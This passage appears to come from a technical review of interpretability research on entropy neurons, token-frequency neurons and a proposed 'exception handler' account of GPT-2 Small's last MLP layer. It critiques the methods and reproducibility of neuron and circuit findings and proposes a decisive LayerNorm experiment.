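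The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general rather than to the particular token the heads are copying. When the team replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second copies, which removes most information about specific tokens, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. The induction heads probably affect the neuron indirectly, because their direct contributions to its input often lower its activation, while MLP layers 8 to 10 and a head in layer 11 have strong direct effects on it. Adding the heads' average output during the first copy had little effect, so the neuron's activation must also depend on another signal. The team suggested that this signal comes from heads that detect duplicate tokens, but did not trace it.

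### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has no information about the next token, its best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. A model can therefore also lower its confidence by moving its prediction toward these frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that do this in Pythia-410M, whose training data is public, and confirmed that the model's higher-entropy predictions are closer to the token frequencies.

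They described frequency as a direction in the space of logits. The vector v contains, for each token, the logarithm of its frequency minus the average logarithm over the vocabulary. Adding a multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. To isolate a neuron's effect along this direction, they mean-ablated the neuron and then restored the part of the logits that lies along v. With l for the original logits and l′ for the logits after ablation,

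adjusted logits = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

Any change in loss that remains after this adjustment did not come through token frequency. Suppose v = (1, 0, −1) for a common, a medium-frequency and a rare token, and ablating a neuron changes their logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The adjustment restores the logits to (2, 1, 0), so the neuron's whole effect came through frequency. If ablation had changed only the medium-frequency token's logit, the adjustment would have left that change in place.

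The main example is 23.417 in Pythia-410M, which moves predictions closer to the token frequencies and usually makes them less confident. Its output weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones, because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. On repeated text, however, clipping this neuron raised entropy, so there the neuron was making the model more confident. Perhaps the effect depends on the model's top token, since lowering common tokens weakens the prediction if that token is common and strengthens it if the token is rare.

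GPT-2 Small also has token-frequency neurons, and about 60% of their effect goes through v. The team estimated the token frequencies for this model from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. Ablating the entropy neurons changed the distance between predictions and token frequencies considerably more than ablating the token-frequency neurons did, which suggests that the entropy neurons matter more in this model.

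### Other model families

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 rescales its residual stream without first subtracting the mean, so the mechanism seems to need only the rescaling. Clipping neuron 31.3228 in LLaMA2 7B had the same pattern of effects as clipping 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small.

About 80% of the effect went through normalization in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may partly explain the difference, as Gurnee and colleagues list a dropout rate of 10% for the retrained GPT-2 models and zero for Pythia-160M.

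Large output weights are also an unreliable sign of these neurons. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for last-layer neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ in five models. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met both criteria had smaller output weights than most others. The argument that training must have kept these neurons for a reason, since it penalizes large weights, therefore doesn't apply to that model.

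### A GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working when the divisor can't change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes versions of the GPT-2 models that were trained further to work with a constant divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three last-layer neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) had the strongest entropy-neuron profile before and after the change. Mean-ablating any of them raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the loss of the version without LayerNorm.

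Part of this result is guaranteed, because a neuron that writes only to ignored directions cannot affect the logits once the divisor is constant. The experiment does show that further training did not give these neurons a new function. A control model given the same amount of further training, but with LayerNorm kept, also showed a much weaker effect than the original, so the training itself had some influence.

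The model without LayerNorm was more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. We would expect this if entropy neurons normally lower the model's confidence, but the researchers think the increase is too large for these neurons to be the only cause.

GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.080 on OpenWebText, only 0.067 higher than the control model's 3.013. That difference includes everything LayerNorm does for the model, of which entropy neurons are only one part. This suggests that a model can do nearly as well without entropy neurons, but it doesn't put a strict limit on what they contribute in the original model, because the altered model could have compensated for their loss.

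### Copying false statements

Induction heads drive neuron 11.2378, so entropy neurons might suppress copying. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then start to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy the false answer, give the one it learned in training, or give some other answer. They mean-ablated all of a model's entropy neurons together and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

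In GPT-2 Small, only 0.3% of answers changed category, although 98 of the 100 random sets changed fewer. Of the answers that had been neither copied nor learned, 3.3% became copies, compared with 0.4% for random sets. None of the answers that had come from learned knowledge became copies, compared with 1.2% for random sets, and 6.2% became something else. The results for GPT-2 Small therefore don't support the paper's broader claim that these neurons favour learned knowledge over the context. The percentages imply that the model was already copying over 90% of the time, so it had little room to copy more.

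The effect also depended strongly on the replacement value. Setting the six neurons to their median changed 0.2% of GPT-2 Small's answers, setting them unusually high changed 7.8%, and setting them to their most common value changed 93.8%. The most common value is normally among the mildest replacements, so the 93.8% probably reflects something odd about how that value was chosen. Across the five models, mean ablation changed between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7% to 9% of the random sets had at least as large an effect.

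### Confidence after further training

Chat models are trained further after they learn to predict text, and this often changes how confident they are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons account for the change. In each model, the study took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Most of the selected neurons were the same before and after the further training, and their weights were very similar, so the study concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

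That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study compared only weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still be active at different times if earlier layers have changed. The study's selection rule also always returns ten neurons, whether or not any of them affects confidence. In a model like Llama-3-8B, the rule's requirement for large weights could exclude neurons that do affect confidence. A direct test would be to record the neurons' activations on the same text before and after further training, and to ablate the neurons in both models.

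## The exception-handler account of the last layer

A second account of the last layer gives quite different functions to five of GPT-2 Small's six entropy neurons. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, March 2026) presented the first part of this account, and *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) extended it to 27 named neurons. Both papers describe the last MLP layer as a program with an exception handler, which in software is code that runs only when something unusual happens. On ordinary tokens, seven usually-on neurons fire together and the layer does little. On unusual tokens, most of these seven do not fire, neuron 11.2123 switches on, and the layer makes a large correction.

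### Neurons chosen by a shift in firing rate

Balogh first looked for tokens on which the layer's nonlinearity matters. The method fits the linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input, then measures what the map misses:

δ = MLP(x) − (Wx + b)

Where δ is short, a single matrix could have replaced the layer. Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through OpenAI's original model and counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above 0.1. Balogh then compared each neuron's firing rate on the quarter of tokens with the shortest δ to its rate on the 5% with the longest. The rates of these eight neurons differed the most.

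| Neuron | Fires on near-linear tokens | Fires on highly nonlinear tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% |
| 11.2 | 99.1% | 26.1% |
| 11.2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% |
| 11.2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% |
| 11.2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% |
| 11.1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% |
| 11.1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| 11.2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% |

Balogh calls the last seven "consensus neurons", and a token's consensus level is the number of them that fire on it, from 0 to 7. As the level falls from 7 to 0, the firing rate of neuron 11.2123 rises at every step, from 0.5% to 94.7%, and the average length of the layer's output grows from 70 to 194.

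The way the neurons were chosen produces some of this pattern. Seven neurons that fire mostly where δ is short and one that fires mostly where δ is long will necessarily tend to fire in different places. The length of δ is also a doubtful measure of how much the layer matters. A neuron with large output weights that fires only occasionally adds a long vector that the linear map can't predict, so δ is long whenever it fires. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, so the search could select one as a sign of heavy processing even though it barely affects which token ranks first.

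To measure how far two neurons avoid each other, Balogh uses

exclusivity = 1 − (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

The seven neurons fire alongside 11.2123 less often than chance would predict, but the overlap is too large to call the relationship a "hard IF/ELSE", as Balogh does. Each of them scores between 93% and 98% with 11.2123, but unrelated neurons can also score high. Since 11.2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and 11.2 on 78.3%, those two would score 89% if they were unrelated, and their actual score is 95.7%. Neuron 11.2 also fires on 18,259 of the roughly 56,500 tokens where 11.2123 fires, or nearly a third. For the other six neurons, the share runs from 15% to 40%.

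### Random groups and an untrained network

Balogh drew 1,000 random groups of eight neurons for comparison. High exclusivity is fairly common among them, but the steep rise in firing is not. Between consensus levels 0 and 7, the firing rate of 11.2123 changes by 94.3 percentage points, while the largest change in any random group was 53.5. The layer's output is 2.77 times as long at level 0 as at level 7, and only 10 random groups exceeded that ratio.

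These comparisons show that the eight neurons are unusual, but a search through 3,072 neurons for the largest shifts should find unusual ones. The random groups were also less able to show a steep rise, because the rarely active neuron in each fired on only 1% to 10% of tokens. A neuron that fires on 1% of all tokens can't fire on most of the real level 0, which contains 2.3% of them. A stricter control would repeat the search for another property, such as how common the current token is, and check whether the eight neurons it finds show an equally steep rise.

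In a GPT-2 Small with random weights, 11.2123 fired on about 78% of tokens at every consensus level, and the layer's output was always about the same length. However, the analysis seems to have reused the neuron numbers from the trained model, which refer to arbitrary neurons in a network with random weights. The trained model's pattern would disappear from those neurons whether or not others had a similar one. A new search in the untrained network would be a fair test, but the constant output length suggests that it would find little.

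The March paper's title refers to the idea that these neurons work as on/off switches. To support it, Balogh used eight neurons, most of them different from the first eight, to predict which tokens were in the top quarter by length of δ. Accuracy was 79.2% using only whether each neuron fired and 78.8% using exact activations. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so neither version added much information, and little could be lost by reducing the neurons to on and off. Exact activations did better at predicting the length of the layer's output, explaining 36% of its variance compared with 22% for the on/off values.

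### The 27 named neurons

In the April paper, Balogh took the tokens on which 11.2123 is strongly active and grouped other neurons by how often they fire there.

| Group | Neurons in layer 11 | Firing rate on these tokens | Function, according to Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 740, 1611, 2044, 2123, 2910 | 90–100% | Reset the prediction toward function words |
| Differentiators | 584, 611, 1602, 1715, 1800, 2173, 2378, 2379, 2462, 3066 | 35–88% | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments |
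| Specialists | 737, 971, 2679, 2709, 2921 | 14–37% | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries |

The seven consensus neurons bring the total to 27. Balogh writes these as a short pseudocode program and treats the other 3,045 neurons as an unreadable store of knowledge that the program directs. The pseudocode summarises activation patterns, and Balogh does not claim that the model literally runs it.

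The core neurons supposedly act as one unit because they fire on nearly the same tokens. Their overlap (tokens where both fire, divided by tokens where either does) ranges from 0.91 to 0.998. Balogh notes that two unrelated neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens would already overlap by 0.90, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence that the neurons act together. The upper end may be weak evidence too. If the calculation covers only tokens where 11.2123 fires, a neuron's overlap with 11.2123 is its own firing rate on those tokens, and a neuron that is always on would score 1. The April paper also reports, at a looser threshold, how much more often each named neuron fires when 11.2123 does. For the other four core neurons the ratio is between 0.98 and 1.01, so they may be on almost constantly rather than switching on together.

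The functions in the table are even less certain. Balogh warned in March that the labels came from each neuron's top tokens and had no independent check, and some labels changed within a month. Neuron 11.2 was first labelled "general punctuation" and later described as signalling that a clause continues. Under the later description it is silent at clause boundaries, where much punctuation occurs. The label for neuron 11.2460 changed from "content words" to words such as "an", "into" and "per", which are not content words.

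*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), a third paper from the same spring, shows how such labels can fail. Balogh trained a simple classifier on GPT-2 Medium to decide when a linear map could replace an MLP layer. The classifier seemed to separate function words from content words, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.62 depending on the layer. But in the three layers tested, 13 features of each token, including its part of speech and frequency, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how much the replacement degraded the model's output. Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other articles, only 47 still seemed to need it. Balogh concluded that claims of this kind should be tested on a second corpus, which neither paper on GPT-2 Small's last layer does.

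### From the whole layer to a single neuron

The ablations in the two papers form a ladder. All of them set activations or outputs to zero on WikiText-103.

| Removed | Tokens | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 11 MLP | Consensus level 0 | +43.3% |
| Whole layer 11 MLP | All | +16.9% |
| Whole layer 11 MLP | Consensus level 7 | +10.1% |
| All 20 core, differentiator and specialist neurons | All | +2.1% |
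| 10 differentiators | All | +1.3% |
| 5 core neurons | All | +0.2% |
| 5 specialists | All | −0.3% |
| 11.2123 alone | Each consensus level | Less than 0.1% |

The 20 neurons account for about an eighth of the increase in loss from removing the whole layer. Removing them together did more damage than the three separate removals combined (2.1% compared with 1.2%), which is unsurprising because they all act through the same final LayerNorm.

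Balogh takes the difference between 43.3% and 10.1% as causal evidence that the consensus level marks where the layer matters. The difference does show that the layer matters more on those tokens, but the layer's output there is 2.8 times as long, so zeroing it changes the residual stream more. Any neurons that tracked the output's length would therefore probably give a similar gradient. Zeroing also removes the layer's average output, so the 16.9% probably overstates how much the model needs the layer's information about the text.

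At the bottom of the ladder, zeroing 11.2123 barely changed perplexity, and neither did forcing it on where consensus was full. Balogh therefore calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal" and compares it to a display that counts votes, which can be removed without changing the election result.

Part of this conclusion follows from the architecture. Neurons in the same layer can't affect one another, so 11.2123 could not have triggered the other neurons or routed a token to them. The name "exception handler" is misleading because an exception handler in software decides what runs next. The neuron can affect the output only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. The ablation shows that this vector has little effect on average loss, but its effect on individual tokens could still be large, because perplexity is computed from the average, where increases and decreases in loss can cancel.

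### Lower probabilities but better predictions

One result in the April paper at first seems to contradict the ladder. The last MLP lowered the average probability of the right token by 0.020 at consensus level 7, but raised it by 0.187 at level 0. Balogh concludes that the layer does harm when consensus is high, and suggests that skipping it on those tokens would save computation and improve the predictions. Yet in the March experiment, removing the layer at level 7 raised perplexity by 10.1%.

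Both measurements can be right. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.01 at another without the layer, and 0.8 and 0.05 with it. The layer then lowers the average probability from 0.455 to 0.425 but cuts perplexity from 10.5 to 5. The rise from 0.01 to 0.05 adds little to the average probability, but it lowers perplexity a lot because perplexity depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is five.

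A layer that made the model less confident would have this combination of effects, as long as the lower confidence also reduced the penalty for bad mistakes. The layer also changes which token ranks first. At level 7, it moved the right token into first place in 7,674 cases and out of it in 3,530, which is a further reason to doubt that skipping the layer would improve predictions.

### Knowledge neurons in the last layer

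Balogh also used the named neurons to question knowledge neurons, the units that Dai and colleagues had found in BERT by scoring neurons with integrated gradients and had linked to single facts. The test applied the scoring to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 top-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the set of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. (The paper describes this as a 36.5-fold enrichment, but the ratio is about 41. The 36.5 is probably the percentage, 7.3 out of 20.)

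Eight of the 27 neurons, including 11.2, 11.1611 and 11.2910, were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. They score highly for answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter", so it is hard to see how each could store a particular fact. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh concludes that the neurons direct information and that the facts arrive through attention.

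The repetition across prompts is good evidence that these particular neurons don't store facts. It is much weaker evidence against knowledge neurons in general, for several reasons:

- The test covers one layer of one model, and the last layer may be an unlikely place to look up a fact. Balogh cites earlier work in which MLPs in middle layers promoted the right answer.
- In BERT, facts of different kinds shared almost no neurons. The GPT-2 neurons fail that standard of specificity, so they are not the kind of neuron that Dai and colleagues described.
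- A high positive score should mean that a neuron raises the right answer's probability, so zeroing 20 such neurons would normally lower it. The 8-point rise suggests that the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues would have left out. Strong interactions between the neurons could also explain it.
- Balogh acknowledges that random neurons are a weak baseline for the overlap, since integrated gradients favour influential neurons of any kind. The paper gives no comparison for the 8-point rise, such as the effect of zeroing 20 other neurons with equally large outputs.
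- Ablating attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.4 points, and the test did not ablate earlier MLPs. It therefore can't show that facts arrive through attention and not through those MLPs.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise is that the zeroed neurons were lowering the model's confidence. The recurring neurons include two entropy neurons, 11.1611 and 11.2910. Removing neurons that lower confidence would raise the probability of the model's top answer, which is often the right one in prompts like these. Zeroing the same neurons on prompts where the top answer is wrong would test this. If the wrong answer becomes more likely, the neurons were lowering confidence rather than suppressing facts.

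A second experiment gives better evidence that the last layer rarely supplies facts by itself. For each of 160 prompts, Balogh added up the outputs of the unnamed neurons and ranked the vocabulary by how strongly the sum favoured each token. The right answer was in the top ten for 18 prompts. It ranked first where few continuations made sense, as with "second" after "300,000 km per", but it was not in the top ten for any of the 15 prompts about capital cities.

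### Where the two papers disagree

The April paper builds on the March one, but several of their numbers don't match. Different definitions explain some of the gaps.

| | March | April | Do definitions explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens where 11.2123 fires | 11.3% | 70.9% | Yes |
| Tokens where 11.2123 is above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% | No |
| Tokens at consensus level 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | Yes |
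| How the seven consensus neurons were chosen | Shift in firing rate | Firing rate, token preferences and output direction | No |
| Layers with the pattern | Six | One | Partly |

In March, a neuron counted as firing if its activation was above 0.1. In April, it also counted if its activation was below −0.1. GELU's output is below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, and the input to 11.2123 is apparently in that range most of the time. The April rule therefore counts the neuron as firing on tokens where its activation is only slightly negative. It also leaves far fewer tokens at level 0, because all seven consensus neurons now have to be close to zero.

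Under the April rule, five of the seven consensus neurons fire at 0.96 to 1.01 times their usual rate when 11.2123 fires, so the mutual avoidance central to the March paper almost disappears. This shows that the earlier pattern depends on counting only positive activations, but doesn't refute it.

Balogh's April paper defines the exception path as tokens where neuron 11.2123 has an activation above 1.0, and puts their share at 11.3%. In the March paper, 6.2% of tokens were above 1.0 and 11.3% were above 0.1. Both papers used about half a million tokens of WikiText-103, so the text is unlikely to explain the difference. The April paper also describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3. These would have to be positive, because GELU never goes below −0.17, yet only 13.1% of activations in the March paper were above 0.01. Most likely, the April paper's 11.3% is the March figure attached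 to the wrong threshold. Anyone could settle this by recording the neuron's activations, since the weights and the text are public.

The disagreement about layers is more important. In March, Balogh reported the pattern in layers 0 and 7 to 11, although the table for layer 9 lists no consensus neurons. In April, Balogh reported that a readable program exists only in the last layer and called this "terminal crystallization". The first paper tested for neurons that tend not to fire together, though, while the second tested for neurons that do.

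That doesn't support the April claim, because the comparison between layers was unequal. An automatic search of all 12 layers found a maximum overlap of 0.384 in layer 10 and only 0.123 in layer 11, which by itself would suggest that layer 11 has less of this structure than layers 7 to 10. The 0.998 for layer 11 comes from the group that Balogh already knew about. Since the search missed that group, its failure to find similar groups in other layers is weak evidence that they have none.

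Tests on larger models have a related flaw. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large using the same neuron numbers, 2123 and the other seven, but these refer to unrelated neurons in those models. In Medium, the test used layer 11, about halfway through the model. The pattern was absent in Medium and weak in Large, and Balogh suggests that it might occur only in small models. The tests give no evidence for or against that, but a new search in each model's last layer would.

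One smaller result doesn't match the paper's own data. Balogh tested whether 11.2123 responds when a reader has to reinterpret the grammar, and found that it did not. The test used 15 pairs of sentences such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". The paper also reports that the model's surprisal was higher for the "scratched" type in 10 of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits (p = 0.018). But the values it lists give 8 of 15 pairs, a median of 0.3 bits and a p-value of about 0.6.

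### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Five of the 27 named neurons (11.584, 11.1611, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910) are also among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified. Random lists of 6 and 27 neurons from this layer would share about 0.05 neurons on average, so the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely reason is that both methods favour neurons that add long vectors to the residual stream. Neither Balogh paper on the last layer cites the work on entropy neurons.

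The entropy account helps explain a result that puzzled Balogh. The five core neurons, three of which are entropy neurons, supply 54% of the length of the layer's output on exception tokens, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh describes their output as a constant offset that the residual stream overwrites. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later layer can overwrite this output, though other neurons in layer 11 could cancel it. The output needs no cancelling if most of it lies in directions that the unembedding ignores.

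The small average also combines opposite effects. Removing the core raised perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus and lowered it by 0.4% at high consensus. We might expect this pattern from neurons that hedge against confident mistakes, but neurons that push toward function words might also produce it.

The main evidence for a "vocabulary reset" is that the core neurons' output weights favour the tokens "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. This is weak evidence for the three entropy neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues chose them for moving all logits by nearly the same amount.

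Balogh also rebuilt the layer's output one group at a time. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the prediction is "moon" before the MLP, shifts toward "the" when the core is added, and returns to "moon" when the rest of the layer is added. Ten of 12 prompts showed this pattern. The intermediate predictions suggest that the core makes function words more likely, although they never occur in the real model, where all the neurons add their outputs at once.

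The core could make common words more likely without pushing toward them. The final LayerNorm adds its learned constant β after dividing, so each logit has one part that depends on the text and shrinks as the residual stream's norm grows, and another part that never changes. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so β is a natural place to store a general preference for common words. The invented example below shows what happens if the core makes LayerNorm's divisor 2.5 times as large.

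| | " the" | " moon" | " cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed part of the logit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-dependent part without the core | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability without the core | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Text-dependent part with the core | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability with the core | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The prediction moves to "the" although the core's output favours no token. "Vocabulary reset" and lower confidence could therefore be two descriptions of the same event. This would also fit Stolfo and colleagues' finding that ablating entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small substantially changes how far predictions are from overall token frequencies.

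The seven consensus neurons may belong to the same mechanism. Balogh reports a cosine similarity of 0.838 between their average output direction and the output weights of 11.2123. If 11.2123 writes almost entirely to the ignored directions, much of that average must lie in them too, unless the similarity comes from a shared component that LayerNorm removes by centring. Nobody seems to have checked this, although the check requires only the weights.

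The two accounts also disagree about when 11.2123 is active. Balogh thinks it detects tokens the model can't yet interpret, such as fragments of words. Stolfo and colleagues found that it responds to repeated text, and that disabling the induction head L5H1 on such text sharply lowers the activations of 11.2123, 11.584 and 11.2910. Repetition would explain the oddly low perplexity in the March results at consensus level 0, where 11.2123 is nearly always on (5.4, compared with 32.3 overall). Balogh attributes this to function words whose next token is easy to predict, but the word after "the" or "a" is usually hard to predict. The next token is easy to predict when text repeats, and often when a word is half finished, so both triggers could be real.

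The claims that 11.2123 has no measurable effect and that it regulates confidence are easier to reconcile. Balogh zeroed the neuron and measured perplexity, while Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated it and averaged the absolute changes in loss. Perplexity is better for judging whether removing the neuron hurts overall performance, and the absolute change in loss is better for judging whether the neuron has any effect. By these measures, 11.2123 changes individual predictions but contributes very little to average performance on Wikipedia text.

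### An experiment to decide between them

The two accounts predict different results when LayerNorm's divisor can't change. A test would mean-ablate the five shared neurons, separately and together, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For each token, it would record the entropy, the signed and absolute changes in loss, and the total probability of a preselected list of function words.

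| Result of the ablation | If the neurons push toward function words | If they control confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Function words, divisor free | Become less likely | May become less likely |
| Function words, divisor fixed | Become less likely by a similar amount | Hardly change |
| Entropy, divisor fixed | Changes | Hardly changes |
| Rescaling the text-dependent part of every logit | Can't reproduce the effect | Reproduces most of it |

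The second row matters most, because under both accounts function words can become less likely when the divisor is free to change. The last row requires choosing, at each token, the rescaling that gives the same entropy as the ablation, then comparing the two predictions.

The comparison neurons should come from the same layer and match the five in firing rate and length of output weights. The remaining core neurons, 11.740 and 11.2044, need a separate test because they are not on the list of entropy neurons. They might do the pushing while the other three change the scale, in which case the core would be two mechanisms that happen to be active on the same tokens.

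The experiment should use Wikipedia and a second kind of text, and report repeated passages, word fragments and other tokens separately. If repetition and word fragments predict the effects equally well at every consensus level, the consensus neurons add nothing to the explanation. If the effects still depend on the consensus level within each group, that part of Balogh's account would hold even if the neurons work through LayerNorm. Because layer 11 is the last layer, a laptop could compute all of these ablations from one ordinary run of the model.

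## Whether neuron findings reproduce

The two Balogh papers report different frequencies for how often neuron 11.2123 has an activation above 1.0, although both used the same model and the same collection of text. A neuron finding can also fail to reproduce in less obvious ways. A second researcher might get the same numbers but reach a different conclusion with an equally reasonable analysis. The neuron might matter only on the prompts in the original study, or the finding might hold in only one model. A finding that reproduces in one of these ways may not reproduce in the others. For example, a measurement can be exactly repeatable but reflect a quirk of the ten prompts used, and a neuron can have a large effect in its own model even if no other model has a counterpart.

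### Running the same code again

GPT-2 Small's weights don't change and an ordinary run involves no randomness, so the same program on the same text should give almost the same number every time. The remaining differences come from rounding. Many programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, and only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128.

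Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated some interventions in three small language models with a different batch size and without cached values. The largest change in the results ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across the models. Many single neurons have smaller effects than this, so Yavuz reran one part of the study in 32-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers takes little extra compute in a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

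Code can also crash. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used a published library to search GPT-2 Small for circuits with each of the library's seven documented search objectives. The search with one of these objectives crashed on all 220 attempts, on the library's own standard task. The bug that Huang found in a program for ablating attention heads was harder to notice than a crash, because the program produced plausible numbers for the wrong intervention.

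### Changing the analysis

Mahale mainly asked how far a conclusion depends on settings that competent researchers might reasonably choose differently. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation method, the source of replacement values, the evaluation measure, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts, taking every option from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the others never met the rule for circuit size.

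The units in this study are GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 whole MLP layers. A circuit is a subset of the 32,491 connections among them. The results are therefore not direct evidence about single neurons, although a neuron study involves most of the same choices.

The circuits shared few connections. Their Jaccard index (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) averaged 0.14 across pairs, with a median of 0.04. Two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size, would score about 0.003.

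Circuits with different connections might still support the same conclusion. Mahale therefore turned each one into a short statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / (N (N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that give statement c. If six of ten analyses give one statement and four give another, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. Mahale's flip rate was 0.73. In the most common statement, 41% of the analyses described a distributed circuit in early layers. In the next most common, 28% described a sparse circuit in late layers.

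Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement, as a comparison with random circuits of the same sizes shows.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.732 | 0.677 |
| Pairs of equal size | 0.275 | 0.423 |
| Both with 10 connections | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| Both with 1,000 connections | 0.513 | 0 |
| Both with 10,000 connections | 0 | 0 |

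Circuit discovery appears less stable than chance in the first row and more stable in the second. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections reach every head and MLP layer, so they always give the same statement and look stable without being informative. The 0.275 is also an average that combines frequent disagreement among small circuits, the kind researchers hope to find, with no disagreement among the largest.

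Standardising one choice helped only a little. The flip rate over all pairs was still 0.59 with the evaluation measure fixed and 0.70 with the ablation method fixed.

Mahale also checked whether two circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

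If two circuits are each right on 72% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on about 60% of prompts (0.72² + 0.28²) and have a kappa of zero. The measured kappa was 0.0146. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The low kappa is weaker evidence for that than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that can barely do the task will make unrelated errors whatever mechanism the intact model uses. Kappa was also below 0.05 among larger circuits that were right up to 95% of the time, but those circuits make few errors, and some of the errors may come from disrupting the rest of the model.

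### When zero and resample ablation disagree

Yavuz's study does concern single neurons, and its conclusion depended on the value used to replace a neuron's activation. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers by how much zeroing them reduced the margin, which is the right option's logit minus the wrong option's.

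| What replaced the 12 activations | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from another capital question | about 0% |
| Average over other capital questions | about 0% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons | about 0% |

The neurons' activations hardly changed from one question to the next. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so zeroing them changed them by about 20 times their usual variation. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer questions in this format, and there is no sign that they carry information about Paris. One neuron, unit 692 of layer 14, had the largest effect on all ten questions, and swapping the two options did not change this.

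The zero-ablation result would replicate in most attempts. Ablating neurons chosen on the first ten questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. On rephrased questions, the ranking of effects across all subsets of the 12 neurons was almost unchanged. Even many repetitions of the experiment might not have revealed that it was a mistake to call them capital-city neurons.

Resampling alone could mislead in the other direction. Values from other capital questions preserve whatever all such questions have in common, so a null result doesn't show that the neurons play no role. Taking the replacement values from unrelated text would help to test whether they do. In GPT-2 Small, the last layer's usually-on neurons, such as 11.2, are the most likely to give conflicting results because their average activations are far from zero.

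The two methods sometimes agree. In a second experiment, on two-step questions, Yavuz also chose neurons by zero ablation in the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and giving them values from another question lowered it by a median of 1.37 times.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

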